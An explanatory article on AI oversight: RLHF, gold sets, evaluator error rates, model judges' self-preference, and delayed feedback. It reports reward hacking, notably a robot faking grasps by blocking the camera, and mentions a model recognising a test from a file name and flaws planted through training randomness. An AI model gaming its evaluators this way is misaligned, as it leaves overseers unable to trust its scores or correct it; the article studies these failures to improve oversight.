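# How AI oversight depends on timely and reliable feedback, and what to do when people cannot check the output

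## What oversight needs from feedback

AI oversight means judging what an AI system does and using that judgement to train, correct or stop the system. A judgement used this way is a feedback signal. Whoever or whatever produces it is the evaluator, such as a contractor comparing two chatbot answers, a program running a test, or an AI model reading another model's work. Developers depend on these signals because nobody can write down the behaviour of a large neural network as a list of rules.

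Oversight uses feedback for training and for monitoring. In training, developers combine many judgements into a score and adjust the system to score higher, so each judgement affects how the system later behaves on tasks that no evaluator has looked at. In monitoring, a person or a program (a monitor) reviews what the system does while it is in use and steps in when something is wrong. A monitor's mistake lets one bad action through or blocks one good one, whereas a mistake that recurs in training changes how the system regularly behaves. Monitoring also needs faster feedback. A judgement that a training answer was bad can still be useful the next day, but a judgement that an agent should not delete a customer database has to arrive before the agent deletes it.

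### From human comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. A video game supplies the number in the form of its score. A good summary or a neat backflip comes with no number attached. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, filled the gap by learning the reward from people's choices. Their procedure runs in a loop of four steps:

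1. The system produces outputs. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games.
2. People compare the outputs in pairs. A contractor saw two clips and picked the better one, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". An answer took three to five seconds on average.
3. The developers train a reward model, a separate neural network that learns to predict which output people will prefer.
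4. The system trains against the reward model, which scores all of its behaviour without a person present. The new behaviour supplies new clips for comparison.

The third step rests on a simple formula. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and the sum over the clip is its total, R. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

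The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is 50% when the two clips' totals are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. To account for human slips, which happen at a steady rate even when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability cannot exceed 95%, however large the lead.

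Reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can judge, so the researchers used a reward model. People then gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. Giving them took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. Even so, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling for an Atari game cost more (about $36 at the US minimum wage) than the computing (about $25).

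The same steps work for text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a later OpenAI project, people compared summaries instead of clips. Leike (2022) reports in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, needed about 50,000 comparisons for some 300,000 training episodes. All these systems train against a prediction of the evaluators' verdicts, so errors in the verdicts and in the prediction both affect what the systems learn.

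Verifiable rewards replace the human and the reward model with a program, such as a unit test or a proof checker, that computes the score. They suit only goals that a program can measure. *Research Update* (2025) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives the quality of software documentation as an example of a goal that a program cannot easily measure.

### Correct, timely and hard to game

For either purpose, a feedback signal has to be correct, has to arrive in time, and has to resist gaming.

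Feedback can contain random or systematic errors. Random errors, such as a tired teacher's occasional slips, average out over many labels. Systematic errors do not, because they recur on the same kind of output. If a teacher marks from a faulty answer key, the class learns the wrong answer, and more diligent marking only teaches it more firmly. The 10% allowance in the 2017 reward model covers only random error. Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with those of a program that knew the true game score and always preferred the better clip. On most Atari games, the human labels did as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's. Human mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and the uneven pace at which they worked may explain the gap. Buying more labels can make up for a loss of that size. On one game, Qbert, training with human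 labels never got the system past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. It is much less clear that more labels of the same kind would have helped there.

Feedback can be correct but too late to use, as when a cook hears at closing time that the soup was too salty. The feedback delay is the time between an action and a usable judgement of it. Feedback can also go stale during training. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their human comparisons at the start, from the play of an untrained system, and then training on the resulting reward model with no further feedback. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained on too little of the later play to score it properly, and the team concluded that human feedback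 has to continue alongside training. The problem is harder outside a simulator. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely used research agenda, that a learning agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for people to check. Such an agent needs to judge well which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something harmless to do while it waits for the answer.

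Oversight needs feedback that is hard to game. When a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, they cut calls short and customers ring again. An AI system can game its feedback without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

OpenAI reported an early and clear case alongside the 2017 experiments. Evaluators used video to judge a robot's attempts to grasp items. The robot learned to hold its empty hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The evaluators approved because they could not judge depth from a single viewpoint. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easy to estimate.

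The case shows how the properties depend on each other. The evaluators' error was systematic because the camera hid the same thing every time, and training can exploit systematic errors. Thousands more labels from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. Giving the evaluators a better view helped, and the team could do this because it had noticed and understood the trick. The harder developers train a model on a flawed signal, the more tricks of this kind it is likely to learn, until its score rises while its true quality falls (overoptimisation).

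### Two meanings of scalable oversight

The phrase "scalable oversight" covers two problems that call for different remedies. Amodei and colleagues used it for a shortage of human attention. In their example, a robot that cleans an office should be judged by how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the work closely for a few hours. Nobody will spend those hours on every training run, so developers rely on signs that are easier to observe, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug scores well on both. The proposed remedy is to divide the limited time between a few thorough inspections and many quick checks, and to learn when the quick checks predict the thorough ones. Hiding dirt then stops being rewarded, because it breaks the link between how pleased the user looks and how satisfied they would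 be after a close inspection. RLHF is a remedy of this type, with the reward model as the quick check.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. In the office, the gold judgement (the best available verdict, used to check the evaluator) is available but expensive. Once the system knows more than its overseers, extra hours may not produce such a verdict at all. Bowman and colleagues took up a proposal called sandwiching to study this problem before it fully arrives. Non-experts oversee a model that is more capable than they are at a task, and experts, who are more capable than the model, supply the gold judgements at the end.

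*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists cost and difficulty as the two sources of the problem. More recent work mostly addresses difficulty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is about supervising training accurately on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalizes the difficulty in the usual way, treating people's true preferences as a function that is hard for them to compute and easy for an AI. It also makes the fair criticism that most of the literature on this version assumes the AI has already learned the right function.

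### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much the shortage or the difficulty matters depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but many are still easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though hardly anyone could spell out the criteria.

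A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new AI model is safe, and a reviewer has to state how safe it is overall. Together the studies are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may be worth little more than a single study if they all rest on the same unproven assumption about how such models work. A reviewer who has not spotted that assumption will be far too confident, and may reach the wrong verdict even if each study is otherwise sound.

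Good results on easy fuzzy tasks are therefore weak evidence that models will do well on hard ones. Language models write well, but people can give reliable feedback on writing because they can tell good from bad. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on hard-to-supervise tasks, human approval does not indicate correctness, and training on approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

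People have long worked with some success on tasks whose results are hard to check. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on poor evidence, that a medium carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Work that is hard to judge directly may also have measurable effects later. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) gives the example of a document on company culture, whose quality is hard to judge by reading it but might eventually show in profits. In both examples, feedback takes time, and the errors must be survivable in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repetition corrects mistakes in most fields, but they worry that when people assess a powerful AI model, the correction may come only after someone has put a dangerous model to use.

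In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although these were the focus of their scalable oversight research for much of 2025. Their best guess at the reason was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels did not benefit from extra reasoning.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

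Most proposals for supervising a more capable system rely on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, people can oversee work they could not have done themselves. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for this claim in 2022 with a wide range of examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

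That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them. Committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. The examples from sport and shopping are better, though in both the audience sees the result quickly and doesn't need to examine how it was produced.

The claim is strongest where the work comes with evidence that is short and easy to check. A proof checker confirms line by line that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, regardless of how the proof was found. Many search problems are similar. Finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set takes one pass through the list. Bug reports bring some of this advantage to ordinary work. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike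 imagined a language model writing a code base too large for a person to review reliably. If another model points to a line and gives an input on which it supposedly fails, the person can run the code on that input to check.

An overseer usually wants to know whether code is free of flaws. One failing input proves that a flaw exists, but ruling out any others requires a search through everything that could go wrong. In an extreme case from computer science, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Defenders of the claim that checking is easier than writing can correctly reply that the claim is comparative, since code may be hard to check and even harder to write. But an overseer needs checking to be good enough in absolute terms.

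Leike himself listed several exceptions. Planting a flaw can be easier than noticing it. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can give a model a hidden behaviour, and a reviewer who does not know the technique will approve the code. Evaluators also lose much of their advantage when they cannot test the work. If code might be malicious, nobody can safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

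Long-run effects pose a similar obstacle because testing for them takes too long. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check what is in the bottle without laboratory equipment, so they judge the pills by how they feel, and poor products flood the market. In the 2023 talk, Leike doubted whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good. A policy's effects can take years to appear, and by then they are mixed with the effects of other causes. Evaluators could promptly approve the policies an AI system drafts, or wait and judge them by their results, but they could hardly do both at once.

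## Measuring how often evaluators are wrong

AI overseers have to measure whether their evaluators' checking is good enough. Exam boards test their markers by slipping in scripts with known marks and counting the mistakes. Overseers can do the same with a gold set, a collection of outputs that each come with a trusted "gold" judgement.

### Building and using a gold set

The outputs in a gold set should come from the same system and kind of task that the evaluator will face, because an error rate measured on easy tasks is a poor guide to the error rate on hard ones. Each output then needs a gold judgement. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical chatbots, two physicians judged each response against a list of criteria, and a further review settled their disagreements. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a group of datasets covering medicine, science, programming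 and other fields, the gold judgements for most faulty solutions also describe the errors.

Using a model to write some of the gold judgements saves money but weakens the test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. High agreement on those 39 samples therefore shows only that an evaluator agrees with that model.

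Evaluators judge the set without seeing the gold judgements, and the overseer calculates two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator approves. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that the evaluator rejects. A single accuracy figure hides the difference between these errors. If 90 of 100 outputs are good, an evaluator who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the bad outputs. Real data can be almost as lopsided. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed some 61,000 physician judgements of chatbot answers to medical questions, and 77% of the judgements were passes.

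The two rates also allow a correction. If an evaluator approves a share S of all outputs, with false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate r, then

share of good outputs = (S − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose an evaluator approves 60% of outputs overall, with a = 30% (the share of bad outputs it approves) and r = 10% (the share of good outputs it rejects). Then only 50% of the outputs are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly includes both error rates in its estimates, and lets them differ between groups of outputs because a judge may be much less accurate on some groups than on others.

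The gold set needs plenty of flawed outputs. If 10 out of 100 flawed outputs get past the evaluator, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Even if none get past, it could be as high as 3%. The numbers shrink quickly once the overseer breaks the results down, which is worth doing in at least three ways:

- **Type of flaw.** In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers assessed arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. They identified the annotated problem in 60% of the faulty arguments, but in only 26% of those that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Some of these flaws may be ambiguous, as Recchia and colleagues point out. The test also shows why overseers should record the reason for a verdict. A reviewer who rejects bad code because of an imaginary bug has given the right verdict by luck.
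- **Difficulty.** Borderline cases are the hardest to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on breast biopsies in which concordance among pathologists was 75% overall and 48% for borderline abnormalities.
- **Time allowed.** Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI test built from real professional work, had experts compare finished pieces of work such as reports and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A reviewer with ten minutes for the same files will have different error rates, so the test should impose the time limit of the real job.

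### Random error and the number of labels

Random error mainly costs money, and the cost is easy to work out. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether model A or model B gives better answers. Suppose also that A's answer is better in 55% of comparisons and B's in 45%, so A's true lead is 10 points, and that each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of which answers the evaluator is comparing.

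1. Count each label as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. With perfect labels the average would be the true lead, m = 0.10.
2. A share 1 − e of the labels is correct and a share e is reversed, so the expected average falls to (1 − e)m − em = (1 − 2e)m.
3. The average of n labels typically strays from its expected value by about 1/√n when the contest is close. Wrong labels hardly change this.
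4. The lead stands out from the noise in proportion to (1 − 2e)m√n. To keep that constant as e rises, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

With perfect labels, about 400 comparisons put the 10-point lead two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If a quarter of labels are wrong (e = 0.25), the overseer needs 4 times as many comparisons, or 1,600. At e = 0.4, the overseer needs 25 times as many, or 10,000. At e = 0.5, the labels are random, so no number of comparisons is enough. The 2017 reward model allows for 10% of answers being random. Half of those would be wrong, so 5% of labels are wrong, which adds about 23% to the number of comparisons needed.

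Systematic error behaves differently. Suppose that evaluators make no random mistakes but always overlook one kind of flaw. In 15% of all comparisons, A's answer is better only because B's contains that flaw, and the evaluators choose B every time. A now wins 40% of comparisons instead of 55%, so B seems to lead by 20 points. With 400 labels the overseer concludes that B is better. With 40,000 the overseer reaches the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. In general,

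expected squared error = (systematic error)² + (variance of one label) / n

and more labels shrink only the second term. Asking more people about each output can even make matters worse. If each person has a 60% chance of misjudging a certain kind of output, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Training can then exploit the error, as it did with the robot's fake grasps.

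### What agreement between evaluators shows

Gold judgements are expensive, so researchers often report the rate at which evaluators agree with each other, which is useful when errors are random. Two evaluators who err independently with probability e agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is G = (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives 2G − 1 = (1 − 2e)², so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(2G − 1). An agreement rate of 71% means that each evaluator is wrong about 18% of the time and that the overseer needs about 2.4 times as many labels as with evaluators who make no errors.

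Agreement varies widely with the question people are asked. It is at the low end in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a chatbot's reply showed a particular kind of undesirable behaviour. Agreement is highest in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of AI agents on professional tasks with drawings, charts and scans. Experts in that test checked finished documents against detailed lists of criteria.

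| What the evaluators judged | Source | Agreement between people | Agreement of a model evaluator with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more persuasive | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 72.0% (with the majority) |
| Which piece of professional work is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8% (a tie against a win counts as half) | 65.7% |
| Whether a reply shows a given bad behaviour | *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 86.7% |
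| Whether a document meets a specific criterion | Singh and colleagues | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The near-perfect figure at the bottom comes from criteria that state the expected value, such as the number that should appear in a certain spreadsheet cell, so the experts were in effect marking with the same answer key. Their agreement shows that the key is easy to apply, but not that it is correct or covers everything important. The difficult judgements were made when the key was written. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the problem and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed the result.

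Without such a key, scores on a scale are especially unreliable. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored AI answers from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

The same people can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. *EUDAIMONIA* and many similar papers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the chance agreement that made the NeurIPS committees look more consistent than they were. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots. Their kappa was 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user but 0.40 for another quality, "Endorse", a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

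Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving evaluators fuller information therefore seems more useful than removing the harsh ones, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases, and nothing the researchers tried predicted it well.

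In the table, the model agreed with the majority on persuasiveness more often than people agreed with each other, but this comparison favors the model because a majority vote averages out much of the individual error. A fairer test removes one person from the group and compares both that person and the model with the rest. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also ran this test, and the model matched or beat the person in 84% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the model predicts what people find persuasive, but it doesn't show whether they are right to be persuaded.

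Evaluators who share a mistake agree about it, so high agreement does not rule out systematic error, however large. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes research in which people and models tagged passages of text by theme. An expert who compared the tags without knowing who had produced them preferred the human and model versions about equally often. For several themes, though, the expert more often preferred the model's tags even where the human taggers agreed fairly well with each other. One expert's opinion cannot settle who was right, but it does show that consensus among the original taggers was a poor substitute for a gold judgement.

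### Errors that model evaluators share

Developers increasingly use AI models as evaluators because they are fast and cheap. Their best-known systematic error is a preference for their own outputs. The *GDPval* grader, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed less well with human experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. One precaution is to use a judge from another developer, as Singh and colleagues did when they chose an OpenAI model for a test that included Google's Gemini. Another is to also report the model's rank under a second judge, as *JHealthBench-L* does when the judge and a tested model have the same developer.

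Changing the developer may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour any model that makes the same mistakes as they do. They measured similarity as agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

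Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

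Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. If the trend continues, model evaluators will miss more of the same errors as people come to rely on them more. The evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025, and it shows a correlation without establishing that similarity causes the higher scores.

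*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found a similar problem when models compared replies to hateful posts, a task with no answer key. The model that agreed best with human experts overall had a kappa of just 0.11 with them, but 0.39 with the other models. An overseer who checked the models only against each other would have thought them much better than they were.

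Shared errors also limit what a panel of model judges can achieve. If the errors of any two judges have correlation c, a panel of k judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.4, ten judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 2.5.

### How many gold judgements a model can save

An overseer can use a small number of gold judgements to correct a large number of cheap ones. The model judge scores thousands of outputs, experts score a random few hundred, and the overseer combines the results:

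estimate = judge's average score on the large set + average of (gold score − judge's score) on the small set

The second term measures the judge's systematic error and removes it from the average. It does not correct individual verdicts, so it helps estimate how good a model is but does not repair labels used for training.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how far any such method can reduce the number of gold judgements needed. If the judge's scores and the gold scores have a correlation of ρ, then n gold judgements combined with the judge's scores are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) gold judgements alone. When the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the gold judgements are worth at most twice their number. A study that would need 1,000 gold judgements without a judge therefore still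 needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many outputs the judge scores.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and also rejects 10 right ones, so half of its 20 rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each gold judgement gives as much information as 1.8 would without the judge. If the judge's mistakes are instead all false acceptances, it approves every answer and doesn't reduce the number of gold judgements needed, although it still agrees with them 90% of the time.

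The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Both the experts and the judge give pass-or-fail scores. A similar limit holds for the standard correction method when the judge gives graded scores.
- The experts score a uniformly random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and the method uses only the scores, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the gold judgements at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a pass.

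The last assumption fails when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each gold judgement could be worth up to four. The limit matters most when checking is about as hard as doing the task. Dorner and colleagues ran tests on a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot benchmark, and found that the gain was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when the judge was stronger, usually much stronger, than the model it assessed. The limit also applies to human evaluators, such as crowdworkers who know less than the model they are marking.

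Skipping the correction is risky even with an apparently good judge. If a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, its average score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Two models' true scores would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly, but leading models are often only a few points apart. A weak judge can even reverse the order. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model gets right all the questions that the judge gets right. Any other question a model gets right is one the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks the model's correct answer as wrong, and the best model gets the lowest score.

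### When no gold judgement exists

On hard-to-supervise tasks, nobody may be able to judge the output reliably. Overseers can still test evaluators by taking outputs that seem sound, inserting flaws into some of them, and counting how many of those flaws the evaluators find. This gives a false acceptance rate for the planted flaws, because the overseers know what they changed. The false rejection rate remains uncertain, because an evaluator who objects to an unaltered output may have raised a false alarm or found a real flaw that nobody knew about.

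Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their datasets may not resemble those of a model trying to deceive. Even honest models can make mistakes that people would not think of planting. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that writes a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The other model could tell from the name that it is being tested, and a human reviewer may not think to check for this. A poor score on planted errors is therefore good reason to distrust an evaluator, but a good score is weaker evidence in its favour.

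A panel of experts can supply the best available verdict when no single expert is reliable enough. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, a clinician working alone identified the error in 34% of flawed solutions, compared with 80% for the best model. The researchers used several clinicians for the gold judgements, and they note that a group might also have done better than one clinician on the test. Panel members should record their verdicts before discussing them or seeing the AI evaluator's opinion, because people tend towards views they have already heard. A panel reduces individual mistakes and exposes disagreements, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. Choosing experts with different training makes shared mistakes less likely.

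The remaining option is to record evaluators' verdicts now and compare them later with what happened. Like a bank that learns only whether the people it lent to repay, the overseer sees outcomes only for plans that went ahead. If evaluators wrongly reject a good plan, nobody carries it out and the mistake stays hidden. Letting a random few of the rejected plans go ahead would reveal such mistakes, but this is reasonable only where a failure would do little harm. Developers cannot do this for dangerous behaviour, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Someone then has to judge how much those substitutes reveal about the model's behaviour in use.

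## Allowing for feedback that comes late

Comparing evaluators' verdicts with later results requires waiting, and an AI system usually keeps acting in the meantime. The system may take thousands more actions before the result of one is known, and its developers may have replaced it by then.

### Tracing a result to the action that caused it

Suppose an AI agent spends an hour repairing a program, and the program still fails its tests. The test results don't show which of the agent's actions caused the failure. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, cites a set of software tasks on which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Common training methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, so when one wrong command at turn 3 makes an attempt fail, they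 penalize the dozens of sound actions after it just as much.

Over many attempts the unfair penalties average out, because sound actions also occur in attempts that succeed, but longer tasks need more attempts. Suppose each of T steps is equally likely to be good or bad, and the final score is the number of good steps minus the number of bad ones. The other T − 1 steps then add random error to any estimate of a single step's effect. It takes about 4(T − 1) attempts to put that estimate two standard errors above zero, or 36 for a 10-step task and 252 for a 64-step one. A pass-or-fail result carries less information than this score, so it would take even more attempts.

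Several methods try to divide credit more finely. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a successful result and estimates how necessary each action was to it. Comparing single steps is more precise than judging the whole attempt, but also noisier, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two and varies the mix from step to step. Other training schemes avoid the problem by having an evaluator approve each step before anyone knows the result.

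The most direct way to check how an action affected the result is to go back and try a different one. Developers save the state of the agent and its surroundings just before the action. One copy then takes the original action, another takes an alternative, and both continue under the same conditions. Zhang shows that the average difference in results over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to the alternative.

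A written log is a poor substitute for the saved state. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever it has a certain fault, and only then. The log does not record the fault, and every run succeeds. The faulty servers might have failed without the restart, while restarting the healthy ones would have done no harm. Or the fault might have been trivial, and a restart would have broken the healthy servers. Restarting is a good general habit in the first case and a bad one in the second, but the logs are identical. Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to prove that text logs alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

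### What delay costs a learner

Delay has a cost even when each verdict clearly belongs to one decision. Theorists measure it as regret, which compares a learner with the best single choice it could have stuck to throughout:

regret after n decisions = total reward of the best fixed choice − total reward of the learner

If one style of answer would have satisfied 800 of 1,000 customers, and a chatbot that was still experimenting satisfied 750, its regret is 50.

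Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost of delay depends on where the rewards come from. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. In an adversarial problem they can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent has picked to mislead the learner. The bounds on average regret are:

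stochastic: regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (Δ × g)

adversarial: regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

Here Δ is how much less an option earns per decision than the best option, and g is the largest number of verdicts on that option outstanding at any time. G is the largest number outstanding across all options at once. The function f gives the regret bound without delay.

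In the stochastic case, delay adds to the learner's loss rather than multiplying it, because verdicts on the same option are interchangeable. A late verdict is as informative as a prompt one, so the only extra loss comes from poor options the learner chooses while it waits. In the adversarial case, an old verdict may no longer apply. Joulani and colleagues' method runs up to G + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives the verdict on its last decision before it decides again. Each copy therefore learns from only a fraction of the decisions.

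Suppose a learner chooses 10,000 times between two options, the worse option earns 0.1 less per decision, and verdicts arrive 99 decisions late. If the bound without delay is the square root of the number of decisions, or 100, the delay raises it to about 110 in the stochastic problem and to 1,000 in the adversarial one.

These are upper limits, so a better method might lose less. Joulani and colleagues knew of matching lower limits only for problems in which the learner also finds out what the other options would have earned. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020), a later paper, covers tasks with many steps. When the learner has the same full information, the paper's regret bound grows roughly as √(K + D), where K is the number of tasks and D is the total delay. For 10,000 tasks with a delay of 99 each, √(K + D) is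 again about 1,000.

AI training can resemble the adversarial problem even without an opponent, because old verdicts become less useful as users' needs change and evaluators adopt new guidelines. Both bounds also assume that the delay is unrelated to how well the decision turned out, which tends to be false in oversight. Working code passes its tests the same day, but a security hole may take months to find, so a learner that counts only the verdicts received so far will overrate risky code.

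### When the verdict concerns an older model

Consider an assistant that gives small businesses advice whose results take ten weeks to appear. Its developer replaces the model every six weeks.

| Model | In use (weeks) | Results of its advice arrive (weeks) | Models in use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–6 | 10–16 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 6–12 | 16–22 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 12–18 | 22–28 | 4 and 5 |

Every result concerns a model that the developer has already withdrawn. When model 4 goes into service in week 18, the developer has all the results for model 1, a third of those for model 2 and none for model 3. If model 1 introduced a harmful habit and its successors inherited it, the first evidence would appear in week 10, and model 3 would be the first model that could correct it. At 1,000 pieces of advice a week, the developer would send out 12,000 before the correction. Waiting for all the results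 on model 1 would raise that to 18,000.

Old results are good evidence about a new model where it gives the same advice as the old one. The developer can check this by giving the current model the questions that model 1 answered. Where the advice differs, nobody knows how the new advice would have turned out, and these changes are usually what the developer most wants to assess. Keeping each model in service for 16 weeks would give six weeks of results before its replacement, but it would keep known faults in use for longer. A compromise is to leave the old model running for a small random group of users.

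### Judging early or judging well

Evaluators who wait know more, but their verdicts may come too late to be useful. They can usually wait longer when training a model than when overseeing a running agent. In training, the best time to judge depends on how inaccurate early verdicts are.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an assistant's advice turns out well. The developer has 1,000 immediate ratings, which overstate the share by 10 points, and a random sample of 50 pieces of advice whose results are known. If the true share is near one half, the estimate from the ratings will typically be about 10 points off, and the estimate from the 50 results about 7. With fewer than about 25 results, the ratings would give the better estimate.

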